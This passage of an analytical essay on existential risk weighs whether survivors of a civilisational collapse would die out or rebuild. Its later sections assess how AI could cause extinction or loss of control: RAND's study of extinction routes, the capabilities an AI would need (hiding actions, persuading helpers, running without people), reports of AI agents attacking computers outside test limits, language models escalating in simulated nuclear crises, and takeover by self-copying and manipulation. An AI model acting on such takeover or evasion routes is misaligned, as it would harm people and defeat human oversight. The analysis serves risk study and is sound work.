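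Baum estimates the yearly probability of an event that has not happened in n years at about 1 in 3n. For 200,000 years without human extinction, this gives about 1 in 600,000. Industrial civilisation is about 250 years old, so the same formula gives a yearly probability of 1 in 750 that it collapses. The 800-fold difference between these estimates comes entirely from the lengths of the two records.

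Baum's objection is weaker for people who have already lost their industry. Survivors living in small, scattered groups would resemble the populations in the 200,000-year survival record more than modern city dwellers do. They might be safer than those populations, since they would have better tools and would know about germs. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that small groups can survive natural hazards for a long time, but not that they would survive whatever had destroyed everyone else.

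ÓhÉigeartaigh emphasises how little evidence there is about human extinction. Some extinction threats are extremely rare, some are new, and others involve several disasters that make one another worse, as happened in past mass extinctions. Data on other animals help only a little. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but few other species live in as many environments as humans do, and none can use written survival instructions. He still considers human extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once.

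### Three imagined collapses

Luisa Rodriguez examines whether people who survived a catastrophe would then die out. She assumes the first deaths have already happened and considers roughly the next generation. She defines civilisational collapse as almost all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communications systems, along with effective government, failing at the same time for more than six months.

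| Catastrophe | Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Major damage, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

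She doubts that the pandemic would cause a worldwide collapse. Most of the experts she interviewed thought that critical systems would keep running somewhere, although a few disagreed because modern supply chains are interconnected. If those systems failed everywhere, she estimates that the remaining goods could support billions of people for only several months to a year. Armed groups would then seize supplies and kill their rivals or let them starve. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but the people they study can usually expect help to arrive.

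Rodriguez thinks most of the violence would end once the remaining supplies could support everyone still alive, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. She expects 10 to 100 million people to be alive then, with enough supplies to last from a year to a decade or more. She calls this period the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation. People could use it to learn to farm, fish and hunt while living on stored food.

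Between 1 and 2 billion people alive today are probably subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks more than 50 million of those who survived would still have the land, tools and skills to feed themselves. The Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very primitive tools, or perhaps as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers using advanced methods.

The best evidence against Rodriguez's optimism comes from European explorers. Members of the Franklin expedition starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well, because the explorers lacked hunting skills the Inuit had developed over generations. Other expeditions died out in much milder places. Rodriguez looked up the skills these explorers had needed in a popular survival handbook and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. Reading about how to hunt a seal is very different from being able to do it, but survivors of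 a collapse would also have knives, matches, fishing rods and time to practise.

In the nuclear-winter case, survivors, mostly in the Southern Hemisphere, would have to get through the first cold years. Rodriguez expects the population to fall to somewhere between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. To estimate the danger from radiation, she uses a 1980s study which found that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout over about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now total about 2,500 megatons, so she scales that share down to 7.5 percent. Untended nuclear reactors could also melt down, but Australia has only one, and the area contaminated by the Chernobyl accident was about a fiftieth the size of Australia.

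She thinks fighting after a nuclear war could cause extinction only if survivors used weapons of mass destruction. Even then, they would struggle to reach every group unless everyone had gathered in one region. If that region were Australia, for example, one side might use nuclear weapons without realising that the fallout would make the continent uninhabitable for both sides.

With only 800,000 people left, some groups might be too small to avoid inbreeding. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000, assuming enough men and women. If survivors were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups could find each other by going to water sources or abandoned cities, lighting fires on high ground, or driving until the remaining petrol went bad after about five years. They might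 avoid one another for fear of infection, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all keep apart for a generation.

Stored food could in theory feed the few survivors for at least 50 years, although much of it would spoil before then. Droughts, storms and disease might reduce the population to tens of thousands. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not if the number of initial survivors is below a threshold somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

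To test her conclusions, she supposes that each group has the same chance p of dying out, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that all of them die out is:

**P(extinction) = p^n**

Suppose the 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance of extinction rises to 45 percent. Rodriguez considers 99 percent too pessimistic for a group of that size but accepts that others might disagree.

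She describes the work as a first step and reports spending roughly 13 to 23 hours on the main questions, using popular books, some academic papers and interviews. She says that her estimates of leftover supplies rely on particularly poor sources. Her conclusion about the worst case is also less precise than it looks. In one sentence she calls extinction "fairly likely", which must be a slip because it contradicts her summary and the calculation. She also says that the extra obstacles raise her probability by "10–20%" compared with the nuclear-winter case. The chance of extinction is at least 10 percent if she means percentage points, but barely higher than in the nuclear-winter case if she means a relative increase.

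### From survivors to factories

Rodriguez's three cases concern survival and leave out second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill defends the stronger claim that survivors would probably rebuild industry. A Happier World's script, which summarises his chapter on collapse, considers a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, the same share as in Parfit's second war. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC.

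The survivors would have much more to work with than people did then. Many machines, tools and buildings would still exist, and engineers could take them apart to see how they worked. Libraries would contain most of what survivors needed to know. Among 80 million people there would probably be some organic chemists and aircraft engineers, and many more who could farm. On this view, humanity would probably recover, though it might take centuries to return to its present level.

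Jehn estimates a much longer time for people who had to start again as hunter-gatherers.

| Transition | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to established farming | About 2,000 years | Early farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years | 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to modern industrial society | About 500 years | Share of workers in farming since 1300 |

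The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These are typical times under good conditions for societies that made each transition, so they don't measure how likely a society is to make one. People in China, Europe and the Americas independently developed complex pre-industrial societies, which suggests that survivors who could farm would probably do the same. Industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Jehn thinks that a return to pre-industrial levels is likely if the Earth is still in reasonable condition, but that further recovery is quite uncertain.

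Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain, so we cannot tell whether it was likely or a matter of luck. Once British methods had spread, no other country had the chance to invent them independently. China under the Song dynasty produced large amounts of iron centuries earlier but did not industrialise. Either it came close and was unlucky, or it lacked something essential.

MacAskill's survivors would not have to repeat this history, because anyone who had seen a tractor or a light bulb would know what to aim for. Jehn points out that Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, but apparently nobody thought of it. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have the designs but no foreign suppliers, so they would probably need between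 China's 50 years and Jehn's 5,000.

### The assumptions behind rebuilding

The case for rebuilding assumes that:

- people survive in many separate places
- they can find and use enough of the remaining stocks
- knowledge lasts until somebody needs it
- seeds and livestock survive the famine
- energy is available without the coal and oil that people have already burned
- whatever killed most people stops killing
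- no second catastrophe strikes before the survivors have rebuilt.

Having survivors in many places lowers the risk of extinction only if the groups face different dangers. Rodriguez says her calculation underestimates the risk if their fates are linked. If there were a 5 percent chance that a single cause would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 percent however many groups there were, over 200 times the 1 in 5,000 she calculated for 80 independent groups. Her geographical argument is therefore strong for droughts and storms, but much weaker for a disease that travellers carry between groups or a change in climate that ruins farming everywhere.

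The remaining stocks could disappear quickly. Rodriguez assumes that people eat perishable food first and waste none of it, which is unlikely during a violent struggle. A commenter on her post warned that if food for a few people were shared equally among too many, everyone would starve. The commenter also feared that hungry people would hunt edible animals to extinction and strip the land of edible plants, so it could support fewer foragers than in the past.

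Knowledge is probably safer, because nearly every country has books on medicine, farming and basic engineering. But some skills are hard to recover from books or surviving examples. Medieval builders could walk into the Pantheon in Rome but could not reproduce its concrete dome. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because they have fewer pupils who might become better than their teachers. People would probably keep simple, very useful knowledge, such as the need to boil water, and lose the ability to make computer chips.

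Starving people would have a strong reason to eat the seeds and livestock needed to produce more food. The commenter on Rodriguez's post added that some people expect modern crop varieties to do worse than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser and pesticides. Farmers would also need hand tools and animal-drawn carts, which few factories now make. But farming could restart from a small number of seeds and animals, and it would have to fail nearly everywhere to prevent recovery. The main danger is that yields would stay too low to free people for other work.

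Energy is a more serious obstacle. Jehn and MacAskill both worry that people have already used much of the easily accessible coal, and according to A Happier World's script, 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it. MacAskill sees this as another reason to stop burning coal now. Survivors could use water wheels, windmills and charcoal, which can replace coal in making iron. Growing enough wood takes a lot of land, but a much smaller population would have land to spare. Metals are less of a problem than Jehn suggests, because abandoned cities would contain huge amounts of already refined steel and copper. The larger worry is that expensive energy would keep growth so slow that a rising population would consume every gain, as happened for most of history.

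How long the cause of death lasts depends on the disaster. The soot from a nuclear war should clear within about ten years, but global warming could last far longer and might make farming harder than it was for the first farmers. A disease could also persist. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they thought such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread widely. Survivors could not simply wait for the bacteria to disappear, and an AI system that prevented people from rebuilding would be even worse.

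### A second disaster during rebuilding

Even survivors who met all the other conditions would need time to rebuild, and another catastrophe could kill them first. Let e be the chance that a collapse leads directly to extinction, and r the chance that the survivors never recover. The total chance of a permanent loss is:

**Total loss = e + (1 − e) × r**

The factor (1 − e) appears because humanity can fail to recover only if some people survive the first disaster. Suppose that rebuilding takes 500 years and each year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second disaster that kills everyone. The chance of avoiding it for all 500 years is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or 95.1 percent, so this risk alone makes r about 4.9 percent.

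That is more than twice the 2 percent chance of extinction that the tournament's superforecasters implied for a nuclear catastrophe. If e is their 2 percent, the total loss is 2% + 98% × 4.9%, or about 6.8 percent. Most of this loss comes from the centuries after the collapse, which forecasts for 2100 do not cover.

The result depends on both the yearly risk and the time needed to rebuild.

| Yearly chance of a fatal second disaster | 100 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
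|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 99% |

The top row uses the natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a likely upper limit. At that rate, natural disasters would almost never kill all the survivors, even over 5,000 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is higher than 1 in 14,000, which they consider almost impossible for natural causes. Anyone who uses it must therefore think that human-made dangers would threaten the survivors, or that the survivors would be much more vulnerable than early humans were.

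A collapse could raise or lower the later risk of extinction. Nuclear warheads, stored pathogens and a damaged climate could outlast the governments responsible for them, and survivors might all live in one region. A weakened civilisation would also be less able to prevent new disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. But people without industry would find it hard to make weapons that could kill everyone, so the risk might be very low for centuries and rise only as they regained modern technology.

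The 4.9 percent should count as additional risk, because a collapse would probably postpone the dangers humanity would otherwise face over the next 500 years instead of removing them. Once the survivors' descendants had rebuilt, they would have to manage nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and powerful AI. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century works out at about 0.18 percent a year, 18 times the risk in the example.

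Disasters that leave survivors matter too, because they could force people to start again. If there were also a 1 in 200 chance each year of a setback that destroyed all progress, completing 500 uninterrupted years of rebuilding would take about 2,250 years on average. The chance of a disaster that left no survivors before rebuilding was complete would rise from 4.9 to about 19 percent. Each attempt would also use up more fuel and usable scrap, so later attempts might take longer.

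These figures apply only to a collapse that destroys industry worldwide. If one full-scale nuclear war in five caused such a collapse, and the others caused no permanent loss, a 4.9 percent chance of a fatal second disaster after a collapse would mean about a 1 percent chance after a full-scale war. Ord's nuclear estimate implies the same chance of extinction or permanent collapse per war if the chance of a full-scale war this century is 10 percent. The example therefore fits his estimate only if such wars almost never kill everyone directly. If the chance of war were 30 percent, his estimate would imply a third of that risk per war, so fatal second disasters or worldwide collapses would have to be rarer than in the example.

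### Worse institutions and values

Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he says that extinction after a collapse and permanent failure to recover are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate a rebuilt world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

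Rodriguez's account of the first years suggests one way this could happen. If armed groups seized the remaining food, their leaders would be well placed to run the societies that followed. Survivors of an engineered pandemic might also accept permanent surveillance in return for safety. Shulman argued, in discussing nuclear war, that democratic institutions may owe a good deal to luck and that survivors starting again might not be as lucky.

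In his chapter in the same collection, Kemp argues that inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. According to Grist, his book describes past civilisations as hierarchies whose rulers took more and more wealth and power, and so contained "the seeds of their own demise". This argument is about why societies fall, but it also bears on recovery, because rebuilt societies organised in the same way might collapse repeatedly before they industrialised, like the survivors in the example who had to start again every few centuries.

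Optimists can reply that the same history includes many recoveries. Extractive empires rose and fell for thousands of years, and industry still developed. Religions and legal traditions have often outlived the states that promoted them, so survivors might keep some of their present values. Separate groups would probably try different forms of government, and people could copy the ones that worked. A recovered world also wouldn't have to be especially good to match the present one, which includes dictatorships and thousands of nuclear weapons. But none of this guarantees that good institutions would prevail. An oppressive government with strong armies can conquer a freer neighbour, and one with modern surveillance might last much longer than Rome did.

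A small difference in the quality of the rebuilt world could matter more than the chance of failing to rebuild. Let v be the share of the future's value lost because a rebuilt society is worse than the one it replaced. The formula becomes:

**Total loss = e + (1 − e) × [r + (1 − r) × v]**

Here the total is an expected loss of value, because a worse society may still be worth a great deal. If e is 2 percent, r is 4.9 percent and v is 10 percent, the total rises from 6.8 percent to about 16 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, but it shows how Belfield could think extinction and failed recovery are unlikely and still be very worried about a collapse.

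If the rebuilt society were 10 percent better, v would be negative and the same formula would give a small net gain. The formula leaves out the suffering and deaths of billions of people, so this gain would not make the collapse a good thing. The estimate depends on whether rebuilt societies would be better or worse than present ones, and past collapses give no clear answer. Baum calls the long-run importance of collapse compared with extinction "a major point of uncertainty on which little analysis has been done". He notes that Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably recover fully in most cases, while a more detailed 2019 study he co-wrote was less optimistic.

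## Scenario studies of AI: which routes leave survivors

The survivors of a collapse can rebuild only if whatever killed everyone else has stopped. After a nuclear war, the danger would probably pass, because the fighting would end and the soot would clear. A misaligned AI that was still running after the first deaths could keep killing, or it could spare the survivors but stop them from rebuilding.

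Not every AI catastrophe would involve such a system, so it helps to sort the scenarios by how long the danger lasts.

| Scenario | How most people die | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to start a nuclear war | Explosions and hunger | When the soot clears |
| People use AI to create a disease | Infection | Usually when the disease runs out of people to infect |
| Uncontrolled AI agents disrupt power and supplies | Hunger and disorder | When people remove the agents or the computers lose power |
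| A misaligned AI with its own machinery attacks people | By whatever means it has | Perhaps never |
| Somebody makes the climate uninhabitable | Heat and hunger | Perhaps not for centuries |
| People permanently lose control to AI | Possibly nobody dies | The loss of control never ends |

Researchers at RAND, an American security and public policy research institute, ran a crisis exercise about uncontrolled AI agents. Participants advised the president about a cyberattack. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents with no known motive, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces. Such agents might be very hard to remove while the networks were running. But they would depend on the same power stations and data centres as everyone else, so a collapse bad enough to kill a tenth of humanity might well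 shut them down.

### How much a lasting danger changes the odds

Suppose a catastrophe leaves 1,000 refuges of 1,000 people each, and each refuge then has a 5 percent chance of destruction every year. If the danger ends after ten years, as it might after a nuclear war, about 600 refuges will remain. If the same danger never ends, about six will remain after a century, and there is a 97 percent chance that none will remain after two centuries.

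This model is too pessimistic if survivors can found new refuges. If they did so as fast as the AI destroyed the old ones, the number would stay roughly constant. The forecast's deadline also matters. If the catastrophe happened today, about 22 refuges with 22,000 people would be left in 2100. That is more than four times the tournament's threshold, so this slow extermination would not count as extinction in a forecast for 2100.

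A lasting danger may explain why forecasters in the 2022 tournament implied such a high conditional extinction probability for AI. Let s be the share of AI catastrophes in which a hostile AI keeps running. Then:

**P(extinction given AI catastrophe) = s × P(extinction if the cause persists) + (1 − s) × P(extinction if it stops)**

Suppose that an AI catastrophe whose cause stops is as survivable as the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe would be, with a 2 percent chance that everyone dies. Suppose also that a hostile AI that keeps running kills everyone half the time. The tournament's figures would then imply these values of s:

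| Group | Conditional extinction probability for AI | Share in which a hostile AI persists |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores | 5% | 6% |
| All superforecasters | 18% | 33% |
| AI experts | 25% | 48% |

The forecasters were not asked to estimate s, and the 50 percent is invented. But the example shows that people who agree on how deadly each kind of catastrophe would be could still differ fivefold on the conditional probability, because they disagree about how often a hostile system would outlast the disaster.

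An AI that let people live but kept them from rebuilding would cause a permanent catastrophe without causing extinction. If a hostile AI persisted in a third of AI catastrophes, and always either killed everyone or blocked recovery, at least a third of AI catastrophes would be permanent, though only 18 percent would end in extinction.

### What a persisting AI would need

An AI would need a lasting motive to keep deliberately killing people for decades. Scattered farmers without electricity would hardly threaten a system that had defeated armies. Their descendants might one day attack it or build a rival, but it could prevent that by destroying their computers without destroying their farms. An AI whose industrial projects were ruining the air or the climate could keep killing people just by continuing those projects, even if it had no goal concerning people.

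An AI would also need machinery that runs without people. Human workers currently provide the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need. An AI that killed these workers too early would soon stop working, and the remaining people would be in much the same position as survivors of a war. This dependence reassured the sceptics in the debate study, but it would protect people only until robots could mine, build and repair on their own, and an AI capable of planning ahead might wait until then.

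Finally, it would have to reach people in deserts, on remote islands and on ships at sea. Only changes to the atmosphere would reach them all without having to search for them.

These requirements are related. An AI that could run an industrial economy without human help could probably also build machines to search the Sahara, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would give too low an estimate. The motive is less closely tied to the other two, because an AI could be capable of exterminating humanity without having a reason to.

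### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed attempt to test whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for a counterexample.

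A collapse that left survivors did not count as extinction. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined three routes: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet.

| Route | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons for so many scattered people |
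| Pathogens | Possible; likelihood unknown | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | A huge industrial effort that would have to stay hidden |

Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. The climate and food models also suggest that some people would survive.

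The finding on pathogens is less reassuring. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as saying that the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk but could not rule them out. People would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill the communities the disease had missed. By then, according to the study, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

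Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This route came closest to refuting the study's hypothesis about AI, and the study calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also says that AI's part in a plan to release these gases is unclear, so people might carry one out without AI.

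According to Scientific American, an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people.

The team concluded that causing extinction would be immensely hard but that nobody can rule it out. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable quotes the study's warning that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. An AI might cause that disaster on purpose.

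The study's hypothesis is hard to refute, because only a scenario that is "conclusively" a threat would count against it, and three people's failure to find one does not show that none exists. The finding that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to the three routes they examined. Some tournament participants imagined an AI that removes oxygen, which would kill everyone without having extinction as its objective.

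Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies halting AI development, because people care a lot about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from Soares's institute, recommends building the ability to halt dangerous AI activities and preparing for international agreements. It considers the risk of catastrophic harm unacceptable in every future it examines except one where such a halt is possible. Part of this disagreement is about values, since two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2 percent could still differ on whether that is acceptable.

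### Would an AI in control have unlimited time?

Critics of the RAND study argue that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors usually kill enough people to break resistance and then rule the rest. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million or so people, roughly 1 in 8,000. Once in control, an AI could use any method to cause extinction, take as long as it liked, and pay or order people to do much of the work. On this view, communities that isolated themselves from a pandemic would only delay their deaths.

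Defenders of the study reply that it examined methods of extinction, and that nuclear weapons don't become deadlier when an AI controls them. They add that even a very intelligent system would have a limited set of tools, so critics who think one of them would cause extinction should name it. The critics answer that governments have killed huge numbers of people under their control with very simple weapons.

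The critics are right that control would remove several of the obstacles RAND found, since an AI in power would not need to hide its factories and could search the same places every year. But "unlimited time" is a strong assumption, because the AI's control would have to survive equipment failures, rival AI systems and changes in its own goals, perhaps for centuries. An AI secure enough to wait that long would also have little to fear from the people it ruled, which weakens the motive for killing them. Any extinction after 2100 would also fall outside a forecast that ends in that year.

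RAND's findings are therefore most useful for judging the threat from an AI that attacks while governments can still resist. They provide much less evidence about an AI that has already won. In that case, the main uncertainty is what it would want to do with the survivors.

### How current systems compare with RAND's list

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning for long periods on their own, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Since then, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, have reported that the newest systems can work alone on longer tasks than their predecessors. METR has also described AI agents attacking real computers outside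 the limits of a test, and the institute has described agents doing the same in a simulation.

These results suggest progress towards two of the capabilities on RAND's list, gaining control of systems and acting without people's knowledge. They do not show that any system has the objective of killing people, since an agent may break rules to complete a task. They also provide no evidence that AI could run power stations, mines and chip factories after the human workers had died. A forecaster might reasonably respond to these results by raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, while leaving almost unchanged their estimate of the probability that such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

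### AI as a cause of nuclear war

An AI would need far fewer capabilities to help start a war than to exterminate humanity. It would not need a hostile goal, and an ordinary failure could be enough. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will soon cause a global catastrophe, because producing enough of them would cost too much compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. They consider AI in and around nuclear forces much more dangerous and outline six ways it could make escalation more likely. However, their threshold for a global catastrophe is only a million deaths.

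The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that current military AI affects the risk of war mainly by influencing human decisions. The report draws on workshops and other meetings with more than 300 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped to fund it.

An AI system might summarise intelligence for a president's advisers and suggest responses. Under time pressure, people tend to defer to a machine that seems objective (automation bias). Leaving the final decision to a human is then a weak safeguard, because that person may lack the time or knowledge to disagree. People who have seen the system fail can make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning. Such a system is also hard to test properly, because there are almost no real cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis.

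Early warning has a similar problem. AI might reduce false alarms by comparing more sources of data, but the reason for a given alarm can be hard to trace. Petrov distrusted the warning he received in 1983, but another officer might trust a system with a better record. If AI halved the number of serious false alarms but officers were three times as likely to act on each one, the risk of a mistaken launch would rise by half.

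Cyber operations could make any warning harder to interpret. An attacker could feed false data to a country's AI systems, and commanders who even suspected tampering might distrust their own information. Some command networks and sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a country that lost one in a conventional war might conclude that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

AI can also speed up a crisis. When both sides can analyse events within minutes, leaders may feel they have to respond as quickly and may consult fewer people. A pause to check the facts can look like weakness. Once a government has launched a strike or moved its forces, its opponent will react to that, even if the original decision was a mistake.

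The Federation of American Scientists describes another danger, which would exist even if no armed forces used AI. If leaders believed that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead in AI, they might sabotage or attack its laboratories and data centres to prevent this, which could start a war.

RAND researchers who examined how AI could cause a major war concluded that it was unlikely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence still discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add protection. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the margin for error is shrinking, but does not claim that war is inevitable. Neither argument yields a probability, and armies have had anything like present AI systems for very few of the 81 years without nuclear use.

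### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models behave in such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choices for that turn before making its own. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the player whose action had changed that it was an accident.

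The usual reluctance to use nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, although they rarely launched full-scale nuclear attacks. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made concessions or withdrew.

Deadlines changed which models won. Against the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne says one model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This gives some support to the fear that faster crises would be more dangerous, but there were only 21 games. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made compromise look like defeat.

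*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned the full set into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

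The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Google's Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when sentences were added saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

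All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. An adviser who received one cautious answer from a model therefore could not assume that it would give the same answer again. The low agreement also makes it hard to call a model "hawkish" or "cautious" in general.

The models look more aggressive in Payne's games than in the benchmark, probably partly because a long contest with a hostile opponent differs from a single multiple-choice question. Jensen and colleagues say their format is not meant to copy how governments use language models, and that no answer is officially correct. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the results matter mainly for the advice leaders might receive. Neither study can show how often real leaders would follow that advice.

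### One war under two headings

An AI-triggered nuclear war could make an AI catastrophe much more likely while adding little to the chance of extinction. Suppose that AI adds 2 percentage points to the superforecasters' median chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, that their median for an AI catastrophe does not already include such wars, and that 2 percent of these wars would kill everyone. The chance of an AI catastrophe would then rise by 2 percentage points, and the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points.

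| | Before | With AI-triggered wars added |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 4.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.42% |
| AI extinction ÷ AI catastrophe | 18% | 10% |

The chance of an AI catastrophe almost doubles, but the chance of extinction from AI rises by only about a tenth. The probability of extinction given a catastrophe falls because the added catastrophes are much more survivable than the others. Someone who became very worried about AI in nuclear command could therefore double her estimate for AI catastrophe and still report the same rounded figure for AI extinction.

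AI-triggered wars are also easy to count twice in this example. Adding the 6 percent for nuclear catastrophe to the 4.13 percent for AI catastrophe gives 10.13 percent, but both figures include the 2 percent for AI-triggered wars. The total should be 8.13 percent if there is no other overlap.

Forecasters also have to decide how large a part AI must play for a catastrophe to count as an AI catastrophe. A war that began because an AI system raised a false alarm clearly belongs under both headings. A war over who would build the most powerful AI is harder to classify, and so is one that began because a president misread a briefing drafted by an AI system. The experts who disagreed about AI's share of the total risk may have drawn this line differently, in which case their answers could differ even if they expected the same wars.

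### Losing control without mass death

Some researchers expect people to lose control to AI without a war or a massacre. The Federation of American Scientists uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which does not mention deaths. Under this definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The change could be sudden or slow. In a "fast takeoff", AI systems take over much of AI research, and each generation helps to build a better one until people can no longer control the result. Such a system could become dangerous without an army of robots, by stealing or earning money, copying itself to vulnerable computers and manipulating what people see and believe. The Federation of American Scientists compares it to a computer worm such as NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion of damage, and to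 the Covid virus. Both spread without anyone controlling them and left nearly everyone alive, but the Federation points out that neither was an intelligent adversary.

In "gradual disempowerment", people hand over control to AI one decision at a time. A company that lets AI set its prices and choose its suppliers may outcompete one that waits for human managers, and governments and armies may face similar pressure. Each step could look sensible to those who take it. Eventually people might no longer understand the systems that run their economy or be able to replace them. This could happen without any single AI being hostile or anyone dying.

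Even an AI that deliberately seized power, as in the scenario Ord found most plausible, might leave most people alive. Killing billions of people would be difficult and could provoke a dangerous response, and the AI might need human workers for years. A small show of force may also be enough to make people submit, as when the Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940.

Researchers on a RAND panel disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's future, The Debrief reports. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not think it was currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra called humans "an incredibly resilient species". Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought that it did threaten humanity's future, and noted that extinction was not the only catastrophe it could cause. Resilience is a good reason to expect survivors after a war or a plague, but a weaker reason to expect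 that people could take back control from more capable systems that ran everything they depended on.

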